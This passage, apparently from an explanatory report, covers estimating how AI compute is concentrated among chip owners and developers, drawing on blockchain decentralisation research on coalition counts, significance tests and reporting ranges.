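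The owner table needs a different procedure because Epoch AI divides a common total of chips among the owners. If a draw gives Microsoft a larger part of Nvidia's sales, less remains for everyone else. Epoch AI also assumes that smuggled chips did not come from the purchases of the largest American companies, so a higher estimate of smuggled chips leaves fewer for the unnamed smaller owners. Drawing each row separately could give the owners more chips in total than the designers sold.

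### An example from blockchain research

Researchers who study Bitcoin have a similar problem, because nobody can observe miners' computing power directly. They usually assume that a miner who added 20% of the blocks in some period had 20% of the power. But mining is partly luck, so a short period can give the wrong answer. Milad and colleagues worked out how much this luck affects the Nakamoto coefficient, the blockchain name for the size of the smallest majority coalition.

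A standard statistical test can check whether a group of Bitcoin miners has a majority of the computing power. Suppose the four largest miners add more than half the blocks in a given period. The test calculates how likely they would be to add at least that many if their true share were only half. If the probability is below 5%, the data support the claim that they have a majority. Bitcoin adds about 146 blocks a day, so a group needs at least 84 of them, or 58%, to pass the test on one day's data. Over a week, 53% is enough.

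Milad and colleagues applied the test to data from five blockchains from 2018 to 2023. More than half of Bitcoin's daily figures failed, while about 80% of its weekly figures passed. On three days in early January 2019, the standard estimate for Bitcoin Cash was two miners, but the data were also consistent with one miner having a majority. The researchers recommend reporting a range of possible values, or at least using a week of data.

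They also conclude that the usual single figure tends to make blockchains look less centralised than they are. This conclusion is less secure, because the code printed with the study appears to set the upper end of the range one too low. If the test can't confirm that the four largest miners have a majority, the true number could be five, but the code still ends the range at four unless the test also can't confirm a majority for the five largest. An analyst who adapts the method should check that the range can extend in both directions.

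Reports on AI compute can adopt the practice of giving a range for the coalition count and drawing attention to its lower end, where the danger is greatest. They can't adopt the test itself, because luck in mining averages out over time, whereas another week of data wouldn't show how Google divides its chips between DeepMind and its other businesses.

Milad and colleagues point out that their ranges don't cover mistakes about who controls what, such as two miners who secretly work together. A simulation of compute shares also leaves out such mistakes. Running more draws can't establish whether Chinese companies would act as one holder, so the two cases need separate tables.

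### What to state with any figure

Choices about data can change a result as much as errors in the data. Ovezik and colleagues show that researchers could manipulate measures of blockchain decentralisation by leaving out small wallets or changing the period over which they count blocks. They mention a court case in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission argued that the cryptocurrency XRP was centralised and the company Ripple argued the opposite, with no accepted method for deciding between them.

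The same is possible with compute. Leaving out everyone except the five large American chip owners raises the HHI for ownership from about 1,300 to about 2,400, which moves it from well below the US threshold for high concentration to well above it. A reader therefore needs to know at least five things:

| What to state | One choice | Another choice |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | By user, OpenAI leads | By owner, Google leads |
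| Stock | OpenAI and Google DeepMind have 54% of the five developers' compute | They have 21% of the 16 million H100e operating worldwide |
| Date | SpaceXAI had about 0.6 million H100e in December 2025 | It had around 1.1 million in mid-2026 |
| Quota | Two developers have more than half | It takes three to reach two-thirds |
| Range | Google DeepMind's Banzhaf share is 29% at the median | It is 38% at the top of the interval |

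The date of an estimate matters more for AI chips than for most industries. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Broadcom had shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in a single quarter, which is more than OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. The numerator and denominator of a share also need to have the same date. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a world total of more than 15 million. Google's 4.98 million is about 33% of that figure, but 25% of the later estimate of 20 million.

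A full statement can be short, as in this example: "In December 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind together used an estimated 54% of the compute of five large American AI developers. The chance that they had more than half is about 75%, if the errors in the estimates are independent. The two companies used about 21% of the AI compute operating worldwide."

The statement should also use the word "compute" rather than "power". *The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much broader measure of one group's power over another, which would combine the resources the group has, the means it can use, the kinds of behaviour it can influence and how strongly it can influence them. Compute would be one of the resources. A government with few chips could score highly because it can pass laws, and a university because it trains researchers.

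The index has been designed but not yet scored. Kim and colleagues suggest choosing its components with the Delphi method, in which experts answer several rounds of questions anonymously and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The index would cover much that compute shares leave out, but compute shares are easier to check, and the index's scores would depend on how the experts compared things as different as chips and laws.

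Some published claims about compute deserve immediate suspicion. One is a percentage without a stated total, such as "two companies have a majority of AI compute". Another is an impressive-sounding ratio between two tiny holders, such as companies with 2,000 and 1,000 H100e. A power score reported to three decimal places is also suspect when the estimates behind it could be wrong by a third.

A coalition count reported without a range is the easiest of these problems to overlook, because a whole number looks exact. The count also ignores everyone outside the coalition. Ju and colleagues showed this by removing the smallest majority coalition from each day's real blockchain data and measuring what remained. Entropy before the removal predicted entropy afterwards better than the coalition count predicted its own value afterwards. If the concern is that the leading developers might fail or leave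 an agreement, the count should be reported with the remaining developers' shares. Without OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic would have 42% of the remaining developers' compute, Meta 36% and SpaceXAI 22%, so any two of them would have a majority.
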